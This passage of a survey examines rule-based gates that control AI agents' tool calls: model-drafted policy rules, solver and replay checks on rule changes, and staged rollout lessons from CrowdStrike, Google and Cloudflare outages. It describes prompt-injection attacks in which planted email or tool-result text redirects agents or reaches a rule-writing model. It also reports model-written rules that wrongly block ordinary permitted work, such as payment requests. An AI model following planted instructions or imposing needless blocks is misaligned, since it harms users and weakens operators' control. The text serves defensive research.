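Only EXTRACT uses a model. The model chooses from a fixed list of conditions that a person has prepared, and it can only write rules of the form "block when this condition holds". Ordinary code then determines whether each rule is FORBIDDEN or PRECONDITION. In an earlier version the model wrote more freely, and some rules were inverted, so they blocked what the policy permitted.

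Even with these restrictions, many candidates could not have worked as written:

| Fault in the candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the user's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Tests an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Waits for something that no available tool can do | 5 | 0 |
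| Covers every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| **All faulty candidates** | **29 of 79 (37%)** | **7 of 53 (13%)** |
| Rules in the final file | 10 | 5 |

The candidates come from five runs over the same document, so the percentages count a mistake more than once if the model repeated it. But without the checks, faults would also have reached the final rules. When Yu and colleagues repeated the process on a separate set of candidates with every check switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

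A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules required customers to log in, but the airline agent has no login tool, so the rule would have blocked every call to all 14 tools. The gate checks its rules when it loads them, and this check removed the rule.

### Two faulty rules

The retail login rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two that log customers in by looking up their accounts. RESOLVE found the fault without reading the policy. For each condition, it has a list of the tools that can make the condition true. Write *T* for the tools that a rule guards and *E* for the tools on that list. The repair is a subtraction:

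*T* becomes *T* − *E*

Here *E* contains the two login tools. With those removed, the rule still guards ten others, including those that cancel and return orders. However, the check covers only one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues built a file of two rules that each blocked the tool the other needed, and the file loaded without a warning.

The second fault passed all these checks because the rule could still run. A telecom company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

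Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. The rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it was correct and refused none of 44 calls, so the fix was to remove it from the payment tool only.

The test flags a rule for a given tool only if the rule refuses at least 90% of these calls. The airline's faulty basic-economy rule refused fewer than that and went into use. Replaying existing rules also can't reveal a clause for which the model wrote no rule. The compiler extracted candidates from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. The retail gate, for instance, never checks whether a refund goes to a permitted card or account.

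### More coverage and more friction

Automatic drafting makes it practical to cover more of a long policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, worked from an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Another team had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had one model write Cedar rules for the whole policy. A program checked the generated rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether they matched the policy's text. The researchers report that the generated rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 handwritten ones, but they don't count how many of the 88 are covered correctly.

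Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs through the new rules. The rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record. They present the high block rates as evidence of coverage, but because the tasks were ordinary, the same figure could mean that the gate would halt ordinary work. The two rules that were triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before any change. A replay can't show whether a live agent would have responded to the refusal by asking for confirmation and continuing.

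In their field tests, Mondl and colleagues saw that developers tend to switch the protection off entirely when the rules are too strict. Gusto's engineers were tempted to do the same when Claude Code prompted them too often. A model that covers 88 rules as easily as 23 can therefore leave a company with less protection if nobody checks how much ordinary work the extra rules block.

### New rules for each task

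Other designs have no standing set of rules, or only a small one, because what an agent should be allowed to do depends on its task. An agent paying a refund needs to send money, while one summarising an inbox does not.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write rules from each user's request and revise them as the agent works. Suppose a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. The first rules allow the agent only to search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes letting the agent read emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts to that name only.

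A solver compares each proposal with the current rules. If *A(R)* is the set of actions that the current rules allow, the new rules *R′* take effect automatically when

*A(R′)* ⊆ *A(R)*

The model can take permissions away but needs approval to add any. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of proposed updates added permissions. A company can have a person review those updates, or it can accept or refuse them all.

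In the main tests, the system accepted every rule change the model proposed, to simulate a careless user. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. When the rules stayed frozen after the first draft, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before the agent had read anything an attacker could have altered. The rate was 0% with human approval, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer. Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt about a single action, which suggests that many real reviewers would be closer to the careless user.

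Yu and colleagues ran Progent again on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own gate. They used the same fairly small open model as the agent and as the author of Progent's rules:

| | No gate | Progent | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Legitimate tasks done, no attack | 79.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Legitimate tasks done during attacks | 64.9% | 52.1% | 67.4% |

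All the attacks that succeeded against Progent came in tasks where the user had not named the recipient's account, such as paying a bill "like last month". A rule drawn from that request can allow a payment but can't restrict who receives it. NOMOS's standing rule allows payments only to known recipients, however the user words the request, so it also refuses to pay some genuine bills.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves, and they used only 16 user tasks, so the difference in legitimate work completed without attacks could be due to chance. They were also only able to test Progent's automatic version. Progent lets a company place fixed rules above the ones written for each task, and a fixed rule about recipients might have closed the gap.

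A richer rule language can help too. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, also have a model write rules for each request, but these rules can refer to information the agent has not yet looked up. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the rule can require it to read the transaction history first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear there. Sapien's rules would have blocked 93–95% of AgentDojo's attacks even if an attacker fully controlled the agent. However, Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces broad permissions.

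### Rules that a model revises from experience

A model can also keep rewriting the standing rules that apply to every task. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a model adds rules to a gate after each batch of failures. The system keeps existing rules automatically, so the rule file could grow as XCON's did unless somebody prunes it.

In *VEPA*, Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) let a model delete, split, merge and rewrite rules as well as add them. At regular intervals, the system receives feedback on which of its past decisions were right, and the model proposes changes to correct the mistakes without breaking what already worked. A program rejects any set of rules in which one rule allows an action that another refuses. A new rule takes effect only after enough cases have supported it, and it loses its force if later feedback contradicts it.

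No person approves each rule change in VEPA, but a person or system has to label past decisions as right or wrong, and those labels largely determine which rules take effect. If the labels come mostly from user complaints, the rules will gradually become more permissive, as they would under a human editor who relied on complaints.

The designs differ in all three respects that matter for control:

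| Design | What triggers a change | Who or what approves it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActGov | Tool descriptions, past work, failures | A program, then an administrator | Before deployment |
| NOMOS | A new policy document | A program | Once per version |
| Sapien | A user's request | Nobody | Once per task |
| Progent | A request, then the results of tool calls | A solver for reductions; a person or a setting for additions | Possibly several times per task |
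| VEPA | Feedback on past decisions | A program and accumulated evidence | At regular steps during use |

### Whether the gate becomes adaptive again

Calling the gate fixed may mean little if a model can rewrite the rules at any time. A guarantee that the same rules always give the same decision matters much more in NOMOS, where one set of rules can govern thousands of decisions, than in Progent, where a set may last for a single tool call.

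Frequency matters partly because of what the model reads before it writes. NOMOS's model reads a company document. Sapien's reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. Tiffany and colleagues use this to answer the objection that restraining one model with another is circular. An attacker who plants text in an email can mislead the agent but can't reach the model that writes the rules. Progent's model reads the results of tool calls when it revises the rules, so planted text can reach it. The solver then guards against that text adding permissions, unless the company has set the system to accept every addition.

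Frequent changes also produce more rules than people can read. Suppose 1,000 employees each give an agent 20 tasks a day. Spending one minute reading each initial set of rules would take about 42 full-time reviewers. If each task also led to two updates, and 6% of those updates added permissions, reviewers would get another 2,400 approval requests a day. (All these figures except the 6% are invented.) Tiffany and colleagues don't expect anyone to read the rules, and present protection without human auditing as an advantage of their approach.

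The third worry is that the agent and the author of its rules may make the same mistakes, especially if they are the same model. If the agent mishandles 10% of cases and the rules also fail in 10%, errors get through in only 1% of cases when the failures are independent, but in 10% when both fail in the same cases.

The evidence on having the same model write the rules and act under them is more reassuring than one might expect. NOMOS used one model both to draft the rules and to run the airline agent. Two-thirds of the changes the agent attempted broke the policy, but the rules stopped nearly all of these violations. The agent usually failed by acting without the customer's confirmation. A model can evidently extract that requirement from a document and still neglect it in a long conversation. Progent also did about as well with GPT-4o in both roles as with the best of the other models that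 Shi and colleagues tried as rule writers.

These results cover failures to follow a rule much better than failures to understand one. The basic-economy rule came from a misunderstanding that changing the model would not necessarily have prevented. The people who wrote the second set of airline rules misread the sentence in the same way, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of the cases Yu and colleagues asked it to judge. Mostofa and colleagues use different models to write the rules and the tests, but they warn that the models may still make the same mistakes because both work from the same documents.

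In reply to all three worries, defenders of model drafting can point out that people can inspect a draft rule before it takes effect. Yu and colleagues could count the faulty candidates, repair the login rule and detach the overdue-bill condition before any of them affected a customer. An adaptive enforcer judges a payment request only when it arrives, so there is no file to check for that misjudgement beforehand. A draft rule also gives the same answer in testing as in use.

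This advantage depends on having time between writing a rule and applying it. When NOMOS compiles a new policy document, a company can spend a week on ten rules, and an editor who compares them with the policy might notice the lost cabin upgrades. During a Progent task, the agent is waiting, so the solver does most of the inspection. The solver can prove that new rules allow nothing extra, but when they do allow something extra, it can't determine whether the user would want it.

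## Checking a rule change before it takes effect

A program can work out what a written rule would do with requests nobody has made yet, so people can check a rule before it takes effect. Some checks use only the new rules, while others compare them with the old rules, with conditions that must always hold, or with past actions.

### Checking rules against tool definitions

The simplest checks catch rules that can't work as written. Each tool has a definition listing its arguments and their types. AWS turns these definitions into a schema, and a validator rejects any rule that tests an argument the tool doesn't have. A solver then looks for conditions that are impossible or always true. One of AWS's sample rules permits refunds to customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". Another permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or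 fewer than 100, which covers every order.

Some mistakes appear only when rules are combined. In another AWS example, one rule permits refunds under $100 to gold customers, while a second forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers. The prohibition takes precedence, so the permission never has any effect. When Amazon's gate finds an error of this kind, it blocks installation of the rules and reports what is wrong.

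A tool's definition may not describe everything the tool does. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants that kept the original descriptions. A rule for a weather tool could match its definition even if the tool also uploaded the user's files. *ToolGuardian* therefore runs each tool and observes its effects before admitting it. With this evidence, its rules were correct for 88% of the 16 tools, a very small sample.

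### Comparing old rules with new ones

Rules that work can still do something their editor didn't intend. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service with one rule:

- Permit viewing if the user owns the photo, **or** if it is a PNG or JPG file **and** not private.

An editor splits this into three rules to make it easier to read:

- Permit viewing if the user owns the photo.
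- Permit viewing if it is a PNG or JPG file.
- Forbid viewing if the photo is private.

The new version looks the same, but it locks owners out of their own private photos:

| Request | Old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ana views Ben's public JPG | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ana views Ben's private JPG | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ana views her own private JPG | Allowed | Blocked |

A tester who tried only the first two requests would miss the mistake. A solver finds it without anyone guessing which requests to try. A program translates each set of rules into a formula that is true for exactly the requests those rules allow, and the solver searches for a request that makes one formula true and the other false. The new rules may be equivalent to the old ones, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each set allows something the other blocks). Here they are less permissive. The editor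 can fix this by dropping the prohibition and adding "unless private" to the second permission.

AWS has proved that the translation is correct, so a result of "equivalent" holds for every possible request. The check is also fast, averaging 75 milliseconds per question on the example rules tested by Cedar's designers (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024). But the solver can't determine whether a difference is a mistake or the purpose of the edit.

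### Narrowing and widening updates

Progent uses a comparison like this to decide which updates need approval. Shi and colleagues call an update a narrowing if it allows no new tool calls, and an expansion if it allows even one, however many other permissions it removes. Only expansions need approval, so between approvals the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink:

*A(R₀)* ⊇ *A(R₁)* ⊇ *A(R₂)* ⊇ …

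This holds even if planted text has misled the model that writes the updates. A company can approve expansions automatically for some tools, such as those that only read trusted local data, and have a person review the rest. Among the fully automatic settings that Shi and colleagues tested, refusing every expansion let the fewest attacks through. But under that setting, the agent in the example of Alice's email couldn't have posted the summary to Slack.

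Rule changes that widen what the agent may do need a different review from those that narrow it. People usually notice when a bad narrowing blocks legitimate actions, but when a bad widening lets through actions that should be blocked, the mistake can go unnoticed for years. An attacker who wants the agent to send money to a new account also needs a widening.

Even so, narrowing an agent's permissions can do a lot of damage. The airline gate allows anything that no rule blocks, so every rule added to it narrows the agent's permissions. The same is true of the retail and telecom gates built with NOMOS, so their faulty login and overdue-bill rules would have passed Progent's test automatically. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service might also try to get permissions removed. Narrowing updates therefore need a check for lost work, even if nobody has to approve each one.

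### Conditions that no update may break

If the old rules let an agent pay strangers, equivalent new rules will too. ActGov's solver therefore tests rules against fixed safety conditions, such as a ban on sending data to a destination that came from untrusted text.

The solver can cover every combination of facts because each fact has only a few possible values. In Zhang and colleagues' design, an argument can have one of six origins and one of ten roles, such as the recipient of a payment. That makes 60 combinations, and adding 20 yes-or-no facts would make about 63 million. The solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once.

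A model proposes the rules from three kinds of evidence. Tool specifications show which actions are risky, records of normal tasks show where the rules are too strict, and records of successful attacks show where they are too loose. Once the rules pass the solver's test, an administrator confirms them, and they stay fixed while the agent works.

Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to use evidence from attacks only to restrict permissions. This is sensible because that evidence contains text that an attacker wrote. But the model can fail to follow the instruction, so the solver or the administrator has to catch any breach.

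The safety conditions also check only that the rules block harmful actions, so a gate that blocked everything would pass. Zhang and colleagues developed rules on AgentDojo and then tested them on AgentDyn, whose tasks are quite different. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 60.0% under rules developed for AgentDyn and 76.7% without a gate.

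They also tried leaving the administrator out. The agent then completed between 28.3% and 53.3% of its AgentDyn tasks, depending on which model drafted the rules. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded, the same maximum as with the administrator. The lack of human review may explain some of the drop in completed tasks, but these rules also went through fewer rounds of revision, were based on less evidence and came from different models.

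### Replaying recorded actions

A replay test shows how much ordinary work a new rule would disrupt. For example, Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* checks access attempts from the previous 90 days against people's old and new access rights and lists the differences. A solver can prove that the rewritten photo rules are stricter, and a replay can show how many owners they would have locked out last month.

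Deterministic gates suit this method well. The gate in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) derives its facts from the conversation, so a program can replay its decisions exactly if the conversation is stored. A gate that tests a classifier's score would also need a record of the score. The method works best when the rules judge each tool call separately. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) replayed Progent's rules on previously recorded runs, but couldn't do so with CaMeL, a defence that replaces the agent's planner and so would have produced different calls.

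A refusal in a replay does not always mean lost work. In Yu and colleagues' replays, many refusals arose because the agent had made two changes after a single confirmation from the customer, and a live agent could have asked again. Some of the refusals may also have been correct, because an agent can complete its task and still break the policy.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another weakness of replays, in systems that assign work to coding agents. The records contain only the work that the old policy let through, and a new policy may change what arrives next. Similarly, an agent that learns a gate blocks a certain tool may stop proposing it, so the records will contain few examples for testing a looser rule. Replays are therefore better at finding changes that wrongly tighten a rule than changes that wrongly loosen one.

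It is also important to replay the whole set of rules. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that combines the scores from several rules into one:

combined score = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*)

Six rules that each give an action a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.47. If the system stops actions that score above 0.4, the six rules together will stop an action that none of them would have stopped alone.

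Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) warns against automatically replacing a test's expected results with the latest behaviour, because the test could then no longer distinguish a fault from an approved change.

### AutoCedar

A new rule can pass all these checks and still not be what the company wants. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) therefore settles what the rules should achieve before a model writes them. In its example, a musician shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track after its release, and everything else is forbidden.

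The system works in four steps:

1. A model turns the requirements into small statements, such as "the track is not under embargo", and proposes how they fit together. A person or another model approves or rejects each one.
2. An ordinary program calculates a target from the approved statements. The target consists of floors, which are requests the rules must allow, and ceilings, which limit what they may allow.
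3. A model writes the rules in Cedar. It cannot change the target.
4. A verifier, which includes a solver, compares the rules with the target. It returns each failure to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the rules, along with an example request where there is one.

For each kind of request that the target covers, the rules have to satisfy

floors ⊆ *A(R)* ⊆ ceilings

Rules that block everything fail this test because they allow less than the floors require. To show how the verifier handles rules that are too loose, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule by hand. The solver found that a producer who was not in the band could now download an embargoed track, and the system prompted the model to tighten the rules. The model gets 20 attempts by default. If none succeeds, the system returns no rules.

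Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy. They used a solver to check whether the generated rules allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. AutoCedar produced matching rules in 178 cases and wrong rules in 19, and failed to finish in three. When the same model wrote rules directly from the requirements, it produced matching rules in 132 cases and wrong rules in 68.

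The approved statements also make later changes easier to review. If the musician decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this album, only that statement needs approval again. The program then recalculates the target, and the verifier checks the new rules against the whole target.

### Whether the target is right

All 19 of AutoCedar's wrong policies had passed their checks. In 16 cases, the target required access that the reference policy denied. In two, it excluded access that the reference allowed, and in one it did both. The proofs were correct, but they showed only that the policies matched their targets.

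A small choice at the start can make a target wrong. If the system records "band member" as a general role instead of linking each member to a band, members of any band could download the album, and no later check would reveal the mistake. Similarly, if the airline's target forbids all changes to basic-economy bookings, a solver will certify the rule that blocks cabin upgrades.

A target can also be incomplete. AutoCedar checks only the actions that the requirements allow or restrict. The album's requirements don't cover deleting tracks, so if the model added a rule that let fans delete them, the comparison with the target would not detect it.

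A model that approves the statements may misread the requirements in the same way as the model that wrote them. AutoCedar can use a different model as the reviewer. If the two models still disagree after three rounds about how the statements fit together, AutoCedar brings in a model from another family. Mostofa and colleagues run a similar risk with model-generated tests. They had people review 390 of those tests, and between 91.5% and 96.9% were correct, depending on the group.

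Spot checks like this are one job left for people. About 10% of the policies AutoCedar completed were wrong, so a reviewer who examined 20 at random would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them. The reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested how well people do as AutoCedar's reviewers.

The other job is to decide what the documents leave open. When the requirements don't say whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. If nothing in the documents settles the question, the musician can decide it instead of leaving a model to guess. The 200 test cases probably understate this problem, because a model wrote their requirements from detailed specifications, which made them more explicit than most real documents.

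Better models may well take over most of the work of comparing statements with sentences. People would then do better to spend their time judging specific requests, such as one from a producer outside the band to download an embargoed track. A solver can find such a request wherever two versions of the rules differ, and the musician can judge it without knowing Cedar.

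## Sending a rule change to running systems

A rule that has passed its checks still has to reach every gate that will apply it. Software companies usually release a new program by staged rollout, installing it on a few machines first and on more only if nothing breaks. But many of these companies send new rules to every machine at once. The most detailed accounts of how this goes wrong come from security software and cloud services. In both, as in an agent's gate, a program that seldom changes reads rules that change often.

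### Why rules travel faster than code

Cloudflare's firewall inspects web requests and blocks those that look like attacks. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes two routes by which changes reached the company's network. New software went first to a site that only Cloudflare's employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three sites with a mix of customers, and finally to the rest of the world. This could take days. Firewall rules took a faster route that skipped these stages by design, and 99% of changes sent that way reached every machine within 2.29 seconds.

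The rules were meant to let the firewall team respond quickly. Criminals start using a new method of attack once it is published, and a firewall rule can protect websites whose owners have not yet fixed their software. The team handled 476 requests for rule changes in 60 days, or about one every three hours, and few companies could put that many changes through a process that takes days.

A new rule can disrupt a running system because rules determine which parts of a program run and how much work they do. Companies treat rules as data, and changing them seems less dangerous than changing code because the program itself stays the same. On 2 July 2019, Cloudflare released a firewall rule containing a text pattern that took an enormous number of steps to check against some requests. The rule was in a trial mode and couldn't block anything, but the machines still had to evaluate it. This exhausted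 the processors that handled web traffic and disrupted websites worldwide for 27 minutes. Cloudflare then promised to release firewall rules in stages, except during active attacks.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs deep inside Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of Falcon went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules, which CrowdStrike stresses are configuration data and not code, skipped these stages and went out faster.

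CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure through four steps:

1. In February 2024 a new version of Falcon gained a way to detect attacks on the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. Its definition listed 21 fields that a rule could test, but the program supplied values for only 20.
2. CrowdStrike's tests used a wildcard, a pattern that accepts anything, in the 21st field. Falcon therefore never needed the missing value. The same was true of the four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April.
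3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required something specific in the 21st field. The program that validates rules approved it, because it relied on the definition with 21 fields.
4. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, reached past the end of the list in the computer's memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them at 05:27. The withdrawal protected computers that came online later, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. Ten days after the release, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were running again.

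The validator failed much as a solver does when it proves a policy correct against the wrong target. A gate that checks its rules against a tool's definition could fail the same way if the definition lists an argument that the software never supplies. CrowdStrike now tests every field with something other than a wildcard, tests each new rule before release, and distributes rules in stages.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

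Google's failure happened in Service Control, a system that resembles an agent's gate more closely. It checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report.

On 29 May, Google added code to check further quota policies and released it region by region. Part of the code could not handle missing values, but the release went smoothly because no existing policy used the new check, so that part never ran. Google had also released the code without a feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers turn on the new check in one region at a time.

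On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's database copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new code had an off switch, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Some larger regions took longer to recover because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Full recovery in one of these regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

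ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on external measurements, found that some requests were refused instead of failing in a crash. Spotify, for example, kept returning an "unauthorised" error. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a lack of permission.

### Cloudflare, December 2025

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a critical vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To do this, its firewall had to examine up to one megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers began to release that change in stages, but noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. No customer depended on the tool, so they turned it off with a second change, which they sent by the fast route.

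The tool relied on a rule whose action was to "execute" the set of rules under test. The engineers followed an established procedure and disabled this rule with a kill switch, but nobody had ever used the switch on a rule of this type. Cloudflare's older proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to process the results the rule would have produced, found none, and returned an error to the visitor. This bug had gone unnoticed for many years and wasn't present in the newer proxy.

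The errors began at 08:47 UTC and ended at 09:12. They affected websites that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. These sites received about 28% of the company's web traffic. The change that caused the 18 November outage had spread by the same fast route, and Cloudflare had started building a staged route but had not finished it.

### Why the staged releases missed the faults

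| | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault already in the program | It supplied 20 values for 21 fields | It couldn't handle blank fields | It couldn't handle a skipped "execute" rule |
| Change that exposed the fault | A rule that tested the 21st field | A policy with blank fields | A kill switch used on an "execute" rule |
| How the change spread | To customers without stages | To every region within seconds | To every server within seconds |
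| Time until the company had undone the change or disabled the faulty code | 78 minutes | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |

In all three cases, rule changes went out by a faster route that bypassed the safeguards for code changes. The faulty code at CrowdStrike and Google had gone through a staged release, but this had tested the code only with the rules that existed at the time. The new rule made the program do something it had never done before, on every machine at once. A company therefore still needs to release new rules carefully, even if it released its gate's software carefully and hasn't changed it for years.

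Cloudflare's December failure also shows that removing a rule can be as risky as adding one. Its 2019 promise was about how it released firewall rules, but six years later the switch for turning rules off still took effect across the whole network within seconds.

A drawback of staging a rule change is that two customers with identical requests may get different answers, because two versions of the rules are in force during the rollout. Each gate is still deterministic, but nobody can predict its decision without knowing which version it has received.

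### Outages and wrongly permitted actions

In all three outages, people lost the use of computers, websites or cloud services, but none of the companies reported that the faulty change had let through an action it should have blocked. The outages are good evidence that a bad rule can stop work everywhere within seconds, but they are not evidence of how often bad rules permit harm. Cloudflare's automatic alerts detected the December outage within three minutes because web pages were failing. A rule that wrongly allowed payments to strangers could spread just as fast as these changes did, but like other false allows, it would probably take much longer to notice.

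Staged rollout offers less protection against false allows for the same reason: it depends on somebody noticing trouble in the first stage. Suppose the company in the earlier invented example tries version 2 of its classifier on 1% of its million daily actions. In one day, blocked actions in that group fall from about 109 to 38, and harmful actions let through rise from one to two. A monitor that tracks crashes and refusals would record an improvement and extend the rollout. To catch the drop in protection, the company could include test actions that the gate must always refuse, such as a simulated payment to a banned account, and stop the rollout if one gets through.

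Some agent gates let a company try out a rule on live traffic without enforcing it. AWS customers can mark a rule in Amazon's gate as "LOG_ONLY", and the gate then records what the rule would have decided without applying it. By default, the gate enforces a new rule immediately. Google's Agent Gateway has a similar mode, and Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends using it to report what "would have been blocked". Like a log of refusals, this report helps find false blocks but not false allows. A rule in trial mode can also still cause a crash, as a Cloudflare firewall rule did in 2019.

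A later Cloudflare failure comes closer to a wrongly permitted action. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task for customers who use their own blocks of internet addresses with Cloudflare. The task was supposed to remove only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank when it requested the list, and the server returned every block. The task then began to delete them all, which cut off the customers' services. In Google's outage, a missing value instead caused crashes and refusals.

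The task worked through the list gradually, so an engineer was able to stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. Restoring them took most of the outage, which lasted just over six hours. If a faulty rule let an agent make payments, somebody would likewise have to recover the money after withdrawing the rule.

### Cloudflare's reforms

The faulty deletion task was part of a safety programme. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced the programme two weeks after the December outage, and Cloudflare completed it in spring 2026. Its central component, Snapstone, releases a configuration change to a growing share of the network, monitors the effects and reverses the change automatically if something goes wrong. Snapstone can handle both data files like the one behind the November outage and control settings like the one behind the December outage. Cloudflare says that "most"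 of its internal configuration changes now avoid the instant route, so Snapstone doesn't cover everything.

The programme also changed how engineers get access in an emergency. In both 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and practised using it with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. Graham-Cumming had reported the same problem in 2019, when engineers couldn't log in because the login system was down and few of them had practised the way around it. A company that uses AI agents to repair its systems should prepare for a similar problem, because a broken gate might block the agents that could fix it.

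In another reform, Cloudflare collected its engineering rules in what it calls the Codex and had an AI code reviewer enforce them. One rule requires a service to check that the systems it depends on are in an expected state before it processes anything. Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that the reviewer flagged nearly 230,000 violations in its first months and withheld approval in almost 16,000 cases, or about 7%.

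The firewall still applies fixed rules, but this puts a model back into the update process, where it helps decide which changes reach the software that runs the firewall. The model judges each proposed change separately, so it is an adaptive enforcer that checks engineers' changes instead of web traffic. A second model extracts short requirements from the longer standards that people write.

Cloudflare in effect rolls out its AI reviewer's rules in stages, and people control several of the steps. An engineer proposes a standard, colleagues comment, and the person responsible for that field approves it. At first the reviewer only gives advice based on the new standard. It can hold up a change only after a separate decision to enforce the standard, and only for requirements marked "MUST".

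A mistake by the reviewer should also do less damage than a mistake in the network. A wrong objection delays one engineer, and a staged release may still catch a fault the reviewer misses. But Reimann doesn't report how many of the 230,000 findings were correct, and engineers who see many wrong ones may stop reading findings carefully, as doctors do when they get many irrelevant alerts. For some requirements, Cloudflare is replacing the model's judgement with ordinary programs that check code in milliseconds.

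Cloudflare claims that the Codex would have prevented both the November and the December outage if it had enforced these rules earlier. That claim benefits from hindsight, because the company wrote the relevant rules after learning what had gone wrong. The code behind the December outage was also many years old. To catch the flaw, a reviewer that examines only new changes would have had to be in place when that code was written, long before language models could do the job.

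### When a gate can't load its rules

Cloudflare's systems now keep using the last good version when they can't read a new configuration, which the company calls "fail stale". If no old version is available, they either let traffic through (fail open) or stop it (fail closed), depending on the product. Google promised after its outage that Service Control would fail open. This is sensible for a quota check, since a few customers exceeding their limits for an hour would do less harm than a worldwide outage. Failing open is riskier for a gate in front of an agent that can send money.

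| Response to a failure | What the agent can do | Main risk | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Anything the gate would normally check | Harmful actions that nobody notices | Low-risk work, such as reading public web pages |
| Fail closed | Nothing that needs the gate's approval | All work stops, including urgent work | Payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo |
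| Use the old version | Whatever the last good rules allowed | Recent prohibitions are missing | Routine edits to rules that already worked well |

Falling back to an old version seems like a safe compromise, but its safety depends on what the update was for. Suppose the gate should be using new rules *R′* but keeps using the old rules *R*. The actions it wrongly allows are then

*A(R)* − *A(R′)*

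that is, everything the old rules allow and the new ones don't. If the update only added permissions, there are no such actions, and the company merely loses some work. But if the update banned payments to an account that a fraudster had taken over, a gate with the old rules would go on paying the fraudster. A company can limit this risk by letting old rules expire, so that the gate uses them for, say, an hour and then fails closed.

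Claude Code can respond in any of the three ways. A company can send its rules from a central server, and each copy of the program fetches them at startup and then every hour. If the fetch fails, Claude Code normally uses the last rules it received. If it has never received any, it starts without them, although rules installed on the computer itself still apply. A company can also prevent Claude Code from starting until it has fetched the current rules. But the central server can't send different rules to different groups of users, so a company can't use it for a staged rollout.

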